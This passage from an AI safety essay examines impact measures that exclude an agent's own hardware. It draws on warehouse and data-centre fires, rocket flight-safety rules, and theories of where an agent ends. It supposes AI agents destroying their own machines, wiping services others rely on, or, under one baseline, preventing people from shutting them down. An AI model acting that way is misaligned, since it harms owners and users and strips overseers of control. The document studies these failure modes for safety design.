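Many robots run on lithium-ion batteries. The chemist Lee Duck-hwan explains in The Korea Times' *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges* (2026) that heat or a blow can damage the separator inside such a battery and cause a short circuit. This can lead to a chain reaction called thermal runaway, which can reignite a fire repeatedly. Lee adds that the danger rises with the battery's charge. A warehouse robot that ruined its battery by draining it would therefore be less hazardous than one that short-circuited it at full charge.

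A fire in a single robot can destroy a warehouse. In February 2019, a faulty charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a grocery-carrying robot at a warehouse in Andover, England, owned by the online supermarket Ocado, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The fire burned for four days. About 100 residents had to leave their homes, and the emergency services closed off the area within 500 metres because they feared that a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia would explode. Four firefighters needed treatment for smoke inhalation. More than 1,000 robots worked in the warehouse, and Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) records the building as a total loss.

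The robot was only part of the cause. The BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that a detection system failed, staff turned off the sprinklers, and nobody called the fire service for an hour. An agent predicting the impact of its own destruction would have to predict events like these too.

In June 2026, a fire that started on the roof of a medical supply warehouse in Tracy, California, burned hundreds of robots. The deputy fire chief said burning lithium-ion batteries give off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, according to KTVU's *Tracy Medline warehouse fire disrupts medical supply chain across western US* (2026). Firefighters wore specialised breathing equipment. Embers started several smaller fires. Debris landed in nearby neighbourhoods, and the mayor told residents not to touch it. All 120 employees got out unhurt, but hospitals across the western United States relied on the warehouse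 for supplies.

Neither accident shows how much harm the robots' batteries did, because so much else was burning. In a warehouse fire in Incheon, South Korea, in July 2026, firefighters tried to keep the flames away from a floor with hundreds of robots, whose batteries together had about the same capacity as those of 20 electric cars. The fire safety researcher Lee Young-ju told The Korea Times that the batteries were a very small part of the combustible material in the building and might not have made the fire dramatically worse.

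Large batteries are dangerous by themselves. In September 2026, firefighters in La Verne, California, spent more than three days managing thermal runaway at a battery storage facility, and hundreds of people had to evacuate because of possible toxic gas (FireRescue1, *Calif. Li-ion battery fire burns for days, forces hundreds to evacuate*, 2026). A data centre with rooms full of backup batteries poses some of the same hazard. The greater danger from a single warehouse robot is probably that it ignites whatever is stored around it.

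An external-only measure can register all of this, but it needs a much longer list of features than the warehouse robot's. With only three external features, a fire that scorches the shelf and the floor scores 2, while one that destroys the warehouse and drives out the neighbours could score at most 3.

### Lost services and data

Losing a data centre can affect people who have never been near it. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving backup batteries to the basement. By the next morning, 647 government services and systems were down, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*. The emergency rescue service could no longer track locations, and officials couldn't use the government's internal network. Physical injuries were limited to one worker's first-degree burns to the arms and face.

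The final count was 709 systems, and the government took 95 days to restore them all, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*. The fire itself took down only 96, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. Officials suspended others as a precaution because the fire had disrupted the temperature and humidity controls and the servers could have overheated.

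Of the 96 systems, only G-Drive, where officials stored their work files, had no backup. It had 125,000 actual users and lost about 858 terabytes of data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

An external-only measure can miss the loss of stored data. A file on an agent's own disk is a physical pattern in its hardware, so a measure that leaves out the disk also leaves out the file. Losing the file counts only if it changes something outside the hardware, for example when an official can't open a document and has to write it again. If nobody needs the document until after the measured period, destroying it adds nothing to the penalty.

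Backups can also reduce the external impact of destroying hardware. The Korean government now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two separate data centres so that it can restore them within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. Another fire in Daejeon could then burn just as many servers but interrupt far fewer services.

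Separate buildings don't always provide enough protection. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. Amazon had divided its Emirati region into three physically separate zones so that one could fail without stopping the others, but the strikes knocked out two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Several banks had outages at the same time, though The National said it was unclear whether the damage to Amazon's buildings had caused them. Six months later, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*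 (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

Damage to one room can harm businesses elsewhere. A fire at a Delhi data centre in June 2026 affected a single data hall, according to the operator's first assessment. Business Standard's *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted* reports that one customer, which sells SIM cards, feared it had lost more than 20 years of business data, and that an internet provider estimated its losses at $2 million.

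No AI agent caused any of these losses, but customers would lose the same services if an agent destroyed the same machines. An agent could also cut off those services without a fire by deleting its own server's software.

### The owner's loss

An external-only measure leaves out the value of the destroyed machine. Suppose a £30,000 robot burns out its computer and motors in an empty yard. Its surroundings barely change, so the penalty is close to 0, but the owner has lost £30,000.

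A designer could list the owner's bank balance as an external feature. This would bring the hardware back into the measure at its market price, but imperfectly. If the robot is insured, the insurer bears most of the loss, so the measure would also have to include the insurer's money. The owner's balance also changes whenever the robot needs a new battery, so the penalty would discourage ordinary maintenance.

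In real accidents, the owner's loss may be much larger than some of the costs to others. Ocado put the cost of the Andover fire at £100 million. The fire service spent £132,107 fighting it and had no power to recover that money from Ocado or its insurers, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado Andover fire unprecedented within the UK*. Ocado's figure covers more than robots, and a measure that left out only the robots would still include the burnt building and groceries.

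The balance may be different for a government data centre. The Daejeon centre first estimated the damage from its fire at 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million). South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection later put it at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The difference suggests that a damage estimate can be far too low if it focuses too narrowly on the machines, though it isn't a precise measure of the harm to the public.

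The owner's loss is the easiest of the five effects in the table to handle separately. The owner knows roughly what the robot cost and can add a specific penalty for wrecking it. The penalty should apply to damage but not to shutdown, so that it doesn't give the robot another incentive to stay on.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

Rocket engineers sometimes plan for a machine to destroy itself. A flight safety system ends a launch that has become dangerous, either by deliberately breaking up the rocket or by a gentler method, such as cutting the engines so that the vehicle can land. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines the term to cover both.

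US law limits the risk a rocket launch poses to the public. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the expected number of casualties must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or an average of one for every 10,000 launches. This total covers falling debris, toxic releases and blast pressure far from the explosion. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites have separate limits. Each member of the public must also face no more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty per launch. The loss of the rocket itself doesn't count towards these limits.

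An example with invented numbers shows how self-destruction can reduce the total. Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of going off course. If it then flies on, it causes 0.01 casualties on average, and if it breaks up immediately, its debris causes 0.001. Without a flight safety system, the expected number is

0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is five times the limit. With a system that works 99% of the time, it is

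0.05 × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁵

This is about half the limit if a normal flight adds no risk. The second term in the brackets covers cases in which the system fails, which the regulation requires operators to include.

The regulation also requires operators to design their rules so that ending a flight doesn't put the public at greater risk than continuing it. If a faulty rocket is over a city and can still reach the sea, breaking it up immediately may be the worse choice.

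Like an external-only impact measure, the casualty limit excludes the machine and counts what happens around it. But the limit applies to the total risk, while an impact measure counts the difference from a baseline. Under the limit, debris that hits a house counts in full, even if the rocket would also have hit the house with its engines off. An impact measure that used the engines-off rocket as its baseline would subtract that harm.

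### When "doing nothing" also causes the harm

The usual no-op is to switch off for one step. This is harmless for an idle warehouse robot, but a flying drone falls when its motors stop.

Suppose a delivery drone is above a playground. The measure compares two external features, the children below and the playground's surface, one minute after the drone makes its choice. If the drone falls, it injures a child and cracks the surface. The table shows how many of these features differ under each of two baselines.

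| What the drone does | Baseline: motors off | Baseline: lands in an empty field |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its motors | 0 | 2 |
| Lands in the empty field | 2 | 0 |

With the motors-off baseline, the drone gets no penalty for falling on the children and a penalty of 2 for landing safely. A measure that penalised only changes for the worse would remove the penalty for the safe landing, but the crash would still score 0. Adding hardware features wouldn't raise the crash's score either, because the drone ends up smashed in the baseline too.

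Simulating later steps doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is idle in those simulations too, so the drone falls unless it has already landed.

A computer that provides a service can create the same problem. If an AI agent runs on the servers that hold a hospital's patient records, and the no-op cuts the power to those servers, doctors lose access to the records in the baseline too. The measure therefore doesn't penalise the agent for the outage it causes by destroying the servers. In 2022, a data-centre failure at a London hospital delayed care more than 100 times, caused one patient moderate harm and cost £1.4 million, according to *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

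The measure could register part of the harm if it compared outcomes far enough ahead. Suppose technicians can restart intact servers in two hours but need three weeks to replace burnt ones. If the baseline includes the restart, the penalty covers all but the first two hours of the three-week outage. If every comparison ends within those two hours, the penalty for the outage is 0. Designers could instead define the no-op as pausing only the agent's own program. The patient records then stay available in the baseline, and the entire outage counts.

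Switching off a data centre's machines can disrupt many other organisations, as recent fires show. On 7 May 2026, a fire broke out behind a data centre in Almere, in the Netherlands, in a technical area separate from the main computer halls. The fire department ordered the operator to cut all power, according to Techzine's *Fire at Dutch data center has many unintended consequences*. The Stack's *Data centre fire knocks IBM's cloud service offline* reports that Utrecht University closed most of its buildings the next day, and that the national statistics bureau and several hospitals and GP practices had outages. The fire also stopped the processing of images from two European satellites, but no images were lost, according to ESA's *Copernicus Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2C Data Production Interruption on 7 May 2026* (2026).

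If an agent had started that fire, a measure with a power-off baseline would have left out most of the disruption, at least at first, because the services would have stopped in the baseline too. It could still have counted the smoke. Techzine's *Fire at Dutch NorthC data center, all personnel evacuated in time* reports that the smoke led the authorities to tell residents to close their windows.

The other fires had similar effects. In Korea, 647 systems were down on the first morning, but the fire itself had taken down only 96 of them. In Delhi, an emergency power shutdown after the fire cut off some of Google's networking equipment and reduced its capacity across the city, according to Dawn's *Google Cloud outage in India after third-party data centre fire triggers shutdown* (2026).

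### A safe default in place of the no-op

In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, switching off leads to a crash, so a baseline in which the agent switches off doesn't count spilled coffee as harm. They suggest using a baseline in which the car follows the road. The seats stay clean in that baseline, so spilled coffee counts. More generally, the designer replaces the no-op with a safe default policy, a simple way of acting that avoids harm but does nothing towards the agent's task.

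Krakovna and colleagues note that it is difficult to define such a policy without reference to a particular task. The idle warehouse robot can stand still, but if it is carrying a heavy box, it should put the box down first. A drone could hover until its battery runs low and then land, if there is somewhere to land. The hospital's servers should keep the patient records available. To write each of these policies, the designer has to know what would go wrong if the machine stopped.

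Rocket operators face a narrower version of this problem and solve it case by case. They have to set limits for when to end a flight, taking into account the foreseeable hazards, the delay before the safety system acts and the possible loss of tracking data. This is practical for a launch that engineers analyse in advance, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose robot that gets a new task every hour.

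A default policy can also cause harms that the agent is then not penalised for repeating. If the default car follows the road but doesn't brake for pedestrians, it hits them in the baseline, so the real car gets no penalty for hitting them too. Adding braking fixes this case, but the designer then has to consider ice, roadworks and ambulances. A default that handles all of them is itself a competent driving policy, and the designer has to trust it before using it to judge the agent.

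The measure can also give the agent a reason to stop people from switching the machine off. If the default policy keeps the hospital's records available, an ordinary shutdown makes the actual world differ from the baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing the shutdown. This is true even though the measure doesn't count any of the agent's hardware. The designer could avoid the problem by making the default policy obey shutdown orders. An outage that staff ordered would then be part of the baseline, while one that the agent caused by burning out the servers would still count.

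## Where does the hardware end in a single embedded machine?

Researchers have at least five tests for where an agent ends and its environment begins, and the tests give different results for whether a robot that burns out its own computer has changed its environment. So far, the warehouse robot's arm, battery and computer have counted as hardware because a designer listed them as hardware. An impact measure that leaves out the hardware depends on that list, and none of the five tests fully determines what belongs on it.

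The robot is an embedded agent, meaning it is physically part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside the world, so the agent never has to reason about itself as a physical system made of modifiable parts.

Suppose the robot stops its cooling fan and runs its processor at full load until the processor fails, damaging nothing else. An external-only measure registers this as impact only if the computer counts as part of the environment.

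| Where the boundary runs | Does the burnt computer count as impact? | Where the test gives no clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit of the agent's complete control | Yes | What happens to an agent that can no longer choose |
| Around a physical region, such as a casing | No | Parts and cargo that cross the edge |
| At the variables that screen the inside from the outside | Not while it runs, but possibly once it has failed | Which of many possible boundaries to use |
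| Around whatever adapts to serve a goal | Yes, if the model has a variable for the computer's condition | Robots that have stopped learning |
| Around the parts that serve the agent or belong to it | No by function, yes by legal ownership | Parts with several uses |

### The limit of complete control

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, follow the rule that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" is part of its environment (chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). They conclude that a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors should usually count as environment, as should a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They also treat the calculation of reward as external, even though it presumably happens inside the machine, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

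The word "arbitrarily" makes this a strict test. The warehouse robot can overheat its processor, but it can't repair the processor or double its top speed just by deciding to. Sutton and Barto don't discuss the computer that runs the agent, but their rule would put it in the environment and leave only the choice of action inside the boundary. Burning out the computer therefore counts as impact.

One of their examples treats a robot's battery this way, as outside the agent even though it is in the robot's body. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and the state consists only of whether its battery charge is high or low. The robot gets 1 point for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

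The rule works less well once the computer has burnt out, because the framework assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a setup in which only sensory information and motor outputs cross the border. Nothing in such a world can kill the agent or alter its processing, so the model cannot represent an agent that drops an anvil on its own head or a robot that burns out its processor. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) suggests representing death as a state that the agent can never leave, as in the earlier result about AIXI. This keeps the mathematics working, but it treats the burnt-out robot as if it were still choosing actions, which have no effect.

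The limit of control can also move. Gupta (2024) argues in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, a robot might at first observe its gripper's position and try to influence it, then simply choose the position once it becomes skilled.

### A casing

A designer could instead draw the boundary around a region of space, as Armstrong did with his sealed box. If everything inside the robot's casing belongs to the agent, the burnt processor doesn't count as impact. This test is easy to apply to a processor bolted inside the casing, but it ignores what each object is for. A parcel in a closed bin inside the robot would count as part of the agent, so the robot could crush it without penalty.

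Drawing the boundary at the casing also gives odd results when parts cross it. Suppose the robot unscrews its arm and leaves it on the warehouse floor. The arm is now part of the environment, so a measure that compares only the environment registers an extra object on the floor but not the robot's missing arm. If the robot then bends the arm, the damage counts, although it would not have counted while the arm was attached.

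### Variables that screen the inside from the outside

A statistical boundary depends on information instead of location. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of a system from the outside. If z stands for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket, then

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b)

Once we know b, learning about z gives us no further information about s. For the warehouse robot, b might consist of its sensor readings and motor commands, z of the contents of its computer, and s of the shelves and parcels. If we know every command the robot sent to its arm, reading its memory won't help us work out where the parcel went.

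Under this division, the computer is inside, so burning it out is not a change to the environment. The sensors and motors are part of the blanket, which is neither inside nor outside, so the designer has to decide separately whether a broken camera counts as a change to the environment.

A more serious problem is that a blanket shows only one of exponentially many possible ways to divide a system, as Beck and Ramstead (2025) point out in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Their algorithm therefore also selects for the division that gives the simplest account of how the system behaves. They tested it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, and its two most common results were both sensible ways to describe the toy. The most common result labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment. In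 the second most common, the stationary balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm also allows the boundary to move. They trained it on 200 simulated flames that travelled along a fuse. It usually labelled the flame as the object, and when one flame went out, the object disappeared. In some runs it labelled the burnt fuse as the object instead, although those solutions scored worse.

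If a similar algorithm tracked the warehouse robot's computation, the object it tracked might also disappear when the processor failed. The failed chip would then count as part of the environment. Self-destruction would start as a change to the agent and end as a change to the environment, so whether it counted as impact would depend on when the algorithm drew the boundary.

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also objects that we need to know where an agent will be at each moment before we can tell which variables form its blanket. Agents may still have blankets, but we can't locate the robot from the definition alone.

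### Parts that adapt to serve a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their test is an experiment. In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

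0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. The experimenter then checks that the mouse stops adapting if its choice has no effect. If the mouse passes both checks, the direction it chooses is a decision, and the cheese is the goal of that decision.

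We could test the warehouse robot by rewiring its arm so that the command to lift lowers the arm instead. If the robot learns to send the opposite command, its choice of command is a decision. But how much its processor heats up depends on the workload and the fan, and that relationship doesn't change to help with deliveries. Under this test, the processor's condition is therefore an ordinary fact about the world, and burning it out counts as impact.

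This answer depends on the model having a variable for the processor. Kenton and colleagues advise that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another, but an agent with a burnt-out processor can't choose to lift a parcel. The designer would therefore have to separate the processor's condition from the agent's choices, for example by recording them at different time steps.

By this test, a robot that no longer learns isn't an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that begins to cool a room. An existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. The same applies to a fixed policy and the training that produced it, so if the warehouse robot stopped learning when it left the factory,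 the agent would include the training process. The test would then give no reason to draw a boundary around the robot itself.

### Function and legal ownership

Many descriptions of robots draw the boundary between agent and environment by function. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* describes a robot as a computational engine coupled with sensors and actuators, with its physical setting as the environment. *Physical AI* (2026) counts the mechanical structure, sensors, actuators and onboard computation as the agent's embodiment. Sutton and Barto's rule puts most of the same parts outside the agent. If the boundary is drawn by function, the warehouse robot's computer is part of the agent, so burning it out does not count as a change to the environment.

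A part's function doesn't always show whether it belongs to the agent's hardware. A charging point that only this robot uses serves it in much the same way as its battery does. If the robot's computer also controls the warehouse lights, it serves both the agent and the building, so the designer could count it as hardware, environment or both.

Legal ownership gives a different answer. The computer belongs to the warehouse company, so destroying it damages someone else's property. This test accounts for the owner's loss but doesn't show where the robot ends, because the company also owns the shelves and the floor. If the company owned the rest of the robot but leased the battery, the boundary between the two owners' property would run through the machine.

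"Own" has another meaning in debates about responsibility. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) notes that these debates often treat some mechanisms as an agent's own and coercion or manipulation as external. It describes this boundary as useful for explanation and law but not necessarily a basic feature of reality. If a hacker took over the warehouse robot and made it burn out its processor, we might blame the hacker and not the robot, but the damage to the chip would be the same. The boundary we use to assign blame may therefore not be the right one for measuring damage.

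### Power, heat and electrons

Even if a designer settles on a boundary, effects cross it whenever the computer runs. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that any computation an embedded agent performs necessarily affects its environment. The processor draws power, and nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. If the robot stays still while its computer uses 100 watts for an hour, the computer releases about 360,000 joules of heat, enough to warm 1,000 cubic metres of air by about 0.3°C if none escaped.

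An impact measure that leaves out a robot's hardware can still include some of the hardware's effects. Suppose the measure covers only things outside the robot, including the warehouse's electricity meter, and the baseline is an idle robot with its computer on. If the computer burns out, the robot uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours less per day than the baseline. The failure affects the meter reading, even though the measure doesn't include the processor. But switching the computer off reduces electricity use by the same amount, so the reading can't show whether the robot switched off its computer or destroyed it.

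The designer could ignore any difference below 5 kilowatt-hours a day. The computer would then have no measured effect whether idle, off or ruined. But the robot could also leave a 2-kilowatt heater running for two hours without penalty.

Heat also undermines the Markov blanket made of sensor readings and motor commands. A busy processor warms the air even if it sends no commands, so knowing its activity helps predict the state of the surroundings even when the blanket's state is known. To fix this, the designer would have to add the casing's temperature and the power cable's current to the blanket. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which proposes Markov blankets as a definition of boundaries for AI alignment, requires them to hold only approximately. This is more realistic for a physical machine, but the designer must then decide how much leakage to accept.

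When an agent predicts its own impact, the computation this takes also has an impact. If the penalty covered all the power the robot used, it might lose more by searching for a careful route than it gained by following one. Orseau and Ring don't have to solve this problem for the agent, because they calculate each possible agent's value from the outside, given the computing time and memory its environment allows. They then select the agent with the highest value, whether or not it reasons about the effects of its own reasoning.

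### An agent that its environment computes

In the standard framework, the agent's calculations happen outside the environment, which makes the agent immortal and gives it resources that the environment can't take away. Orseau and Ring remove this separation entirely, in two stages.

In the first stage, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment. At each step, the agent's current code outputs a proposed next version, and the environment returns the version that will run. The two may differ because a technician has updated the software or a memory chip has failed. An imaginary outside machine with unlimited computing power still carries out the agent's calculations.

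In the second stage, the environment also does the computing. The result is a space-time embedded agent, whose value after a history H is

V(H) = Σ ρ(π | H) · [γ · u(H, π) + V(H, π)]

Here π is what the environment might turn the agent's code into next, and ρ is the probability that it does so. The sum runs over every possible π. The utility function u scores the history with π added, and γ is the weight of that step. The formula has no separate term for actions, because the environment produces everything that happens after the start. The designer chooses only the initial code, up to a maximum length.

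Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a particular set of cells, perhaps a square. It has a critical pattern called its "heart", and the agent's utility is 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent may need to learn to avoid them. The heart can also drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring write that once the agent and environment interact, the boundary between them "may quickly blur or disappear". From then on, π can be viewed as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function scores, which can be the whole world.

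In this limiting case, all hardware is part of the environment. A burnt computer counts as a change to the world, like a broken vase, if the measured state includes it. The designer no longer has to ask whether the computer belongs to the agent but still has to choose what to measure. If the agent starts in a square of 10 × 10 cells and the measure covers only that square, it registers a large change when the agent drifts away unharmed but no further change when a glider later destroys the agent's heart elsewhere.

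The baseline also needs a new definition, because the agent has no separate "do nothing" action. A designer could compare the actual world with one that began with different code, such as a program that only idles, though Orseau and Ring don't propose an impact measure themselves. The comparison would need a good model of how the world changes from one state to the next, and they acknowledge that we know little about this for the real universe.

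### Is agency relative to a frame?

The five tests may be imperfect attempts to find one true boundary, or no such boundary may exist. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the second view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that nobody can determine whether a system has agency without adopting a frame of reference.

They start from a definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition requires a prior choice:

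- The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. To rule this out, we need a principle for which goals are meaningful.
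- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive only if we decide that this kind of change is enough.

A frame is the set of all four choices. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest that the choice could depend on how well each frame predicts or explains a system's behaviour.

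The argument shows convincingly that we must choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good, so calling the choices "arbitrary" overstates the conclusion. Treating the warehouse robot as the agent helps us predict where parcels will go, while grouping half its arm with a nearby lamp doesn't.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, develop the idea that whether something counts as an agent should depend on whether treating it as one helps predict its behaviour. They note that any variable can count as an agent if its goal is constant, since every action then serves the goal equally well. This description is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict what the variable will do. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also changes in response to its circumstances.

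Their work also shows that two different boundaries around an agent can both be accurate. In a common type of learning system, an actor is trained to choose actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict how much reward those actions will bring, so neither directly maximises reward. A simpler model that treats them as one reward-maximising agent still summarises the detailed model accurately. If the warehouse robot ran its actor and critic on separate chips, the critic's chip would be outside the actor in the detailed model but inside the agent in the simpler one. If that chip burned out, the designer couldn't tell from predictive accuracy alone whether to count the damage as impact.

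Other recent papers accept that agency is relative, but only within limits. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats an agent's goal as something an observer attributes to it, so another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Experiments can still test how the machine and its environment physically behave. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agency relative to what we choose to observe and over what period, but denies that agency is therefore an arbitrary effect of the observer. It compares systems only when those choices match.

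Rival accounts identify agency by how a system works. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases agency on a system's ability to regenerate the constraints that keep it going, and aims to make claims about agency falsifiable at a stated scale. The warehouse robot can't make itself a new processor, so it would probably fail this theory's condition for autonomy. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that external accounts can give different answers depending on the level of agency the observer assumes.

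*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough evidence of agency, because a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when constraints stop the body from carrying out its intentions. By the same reasoning, the warehouse robot would keep its capacity for agency if it lost its arm, but not if its computer burnt out. The computer is therefore central to the agent, but that doesn't mean the impact measure should leave it out, because what makes something an agent is a different question from what people don't want it to break.

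### Does the impact score depend on the frame too?

Burning out the processor does the same damage wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Whether the boundary affects the score depends on how the designer writes the measure. If the measure compares a fixed list of features containing the shelf, the floor and the processor, burning out the processor changes one feature and scores 1 regardless of the boundary. If the measure instead compares everything outside the agent, the same act scores 1 under Sutton and Barto's rule and 0 if the casing is the boundary.

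Measures of ability are harder to separate from where the agent-environment boundary is drawn, because attainable utility depends on what the agent observes and what it can choose. Jiang (2019) makes this point about values in reinforcement learning generally in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Researchers can often treat a pre-processing step as part of either the agent or the environment, and the optimal values depend on which they choose.

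For example, suppose software in the robot's camera removes colour from every image, and an auxiliary goal is to sort red parcels from blue ones. If the software belongs to the environment, the robot can only guess, so its ability is 0.5. If the software belongs to the agent and the agent could change it, the robot's ability might be 0.9. The table shows the penalties for two kinds of damage when sorting is the only auxiliary goal.

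| What the robot does | Software in the environment | Software in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Burns out its computer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Permanently ruins the camera's colour sensor | 0 | 0.4 |

Dividing by the original ability, as Turner and colleagues do, raises both scores for the burnt computer to 1, but the colour sensor still scores 0 in one frame and about 0.44 in the other.

The baseline can also depend on the frame. Sutton and Barto note that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with one making high-level decisions and another carrying them out. Suppose the warehouse robot is holding a heavy box. If the agent is only the high-level planner, doing nothing leaves the motor controller running, and the box stays up. If the agent is the whole robot, doing nothing cuts power to the motors, and the box falls. Dropping the box counts as impact in the first frame but not in the second,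 because there the box also falls in the baseline.

Whether damage is permanent can depend on the point of view being modelled. Christov-Moore and colleagues define terminal states relative to the agent, so a robot with a burnt-out processor has reached one even if a technician with a spare processor would consider the damage a temporary fault.

Designers can keep scores comparable by fixing the boundary between the robot and its environment before the robot starts work. Letting the boundary follow what the robot controls is riskier. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent's self could expand to include other things and agents that coordinate reliably with it, and they hope this would lead it to care for them. But if an impact measure left out the self, a robot that controlled a conveyor belt reliably enough for the belt to count as part of itself could wreck the belt without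 penalty.

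## Which machines count when the agent runs on many or builds others?

An agent that runs on several machines can keep working after losing one, so a measure of its ability may barely change, while a measure that lists the machines would include the loss. Most ability measures depend on what one particular agent can do, so they can also miss the actions of other machines that the agent builds.

### A remote robot, a swarm and a language model

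So far, the warehouse robot has carried its own computer. Suppose instead that a server in another city steers it and 40 other robots. If the robot drives into a wall and breaks, the server is unharmed and could steer a replacement the same day. But all 41 robots stop if the server burns out, even though none of them is damaged.

A swarm is a group of machines that work together, usually without a central computer. Suppose ten robots, each with its own computer and battery, carry pallets around the warehouse, and one robot rams and damages another. If the whole swarm is the agent, the damage is to the agent's own hardware, and an external-only measure scores it 0. If each robot is a separate agent, the damaged robot is part of the first robot's environment, and the score is 1.

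A language-model agent may have no fixed machine. The model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it produces. A company can keep copies of them in several data centres, where each server handles requests from many users. The agent is then a program that sends its requests to whichever server is free.

Self-destruction could mean several different acts for each of these agents, with different costs to other people.

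| What the agent does | Remotely steered robot | Swarm of ten | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends its own process | One robot stops until someone restarts the process | One robot stops, perhaps blocking an aisle | One user's task stops |
| Deletes a copy of its software or weights | Up to 41 robots stop until someone reinstalls the software | One robot needs new software, which another could supply | Other copies take over, perhaps more slowly |
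| Wrecks a machine | 41 robots stop until the owner replaces the server | The owner loses one robot | Other users lose capacity and any work stored only on that server |

Excluding a shared server from the impact measure because the agent runs on it also excludes everyone else's work on that server. Damage to that work then counts only if it has effects elsewhere, as with the data-centre fires. It is safer to exclude only the agent's own processes and files and treat the rest of the server as part of the environment.

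### One copy lost among ten

Suppose ten £20,000 servers hold identical copies of the software that steers the warehouse robot, and any one of them can steer it alone. The robot's average ability at its three auxiliary goals is 0.5, as before. If one server burns out, another takes over and the average stays at 0.5, so the penalty is 0 even though the owner has lost £20,000.

Spare servers do have some value to the agent, because the others might fail. Suppose each server has an independent 10% chance of failing before the next job. With n servers, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1ⁿ, so the expected ability is

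0.5 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

The table shows the penalty for destroying one server, which depends on how many are left.

| Working servers | Penalty for lost ability | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 9 | 0.00000000045 | £20,000 |
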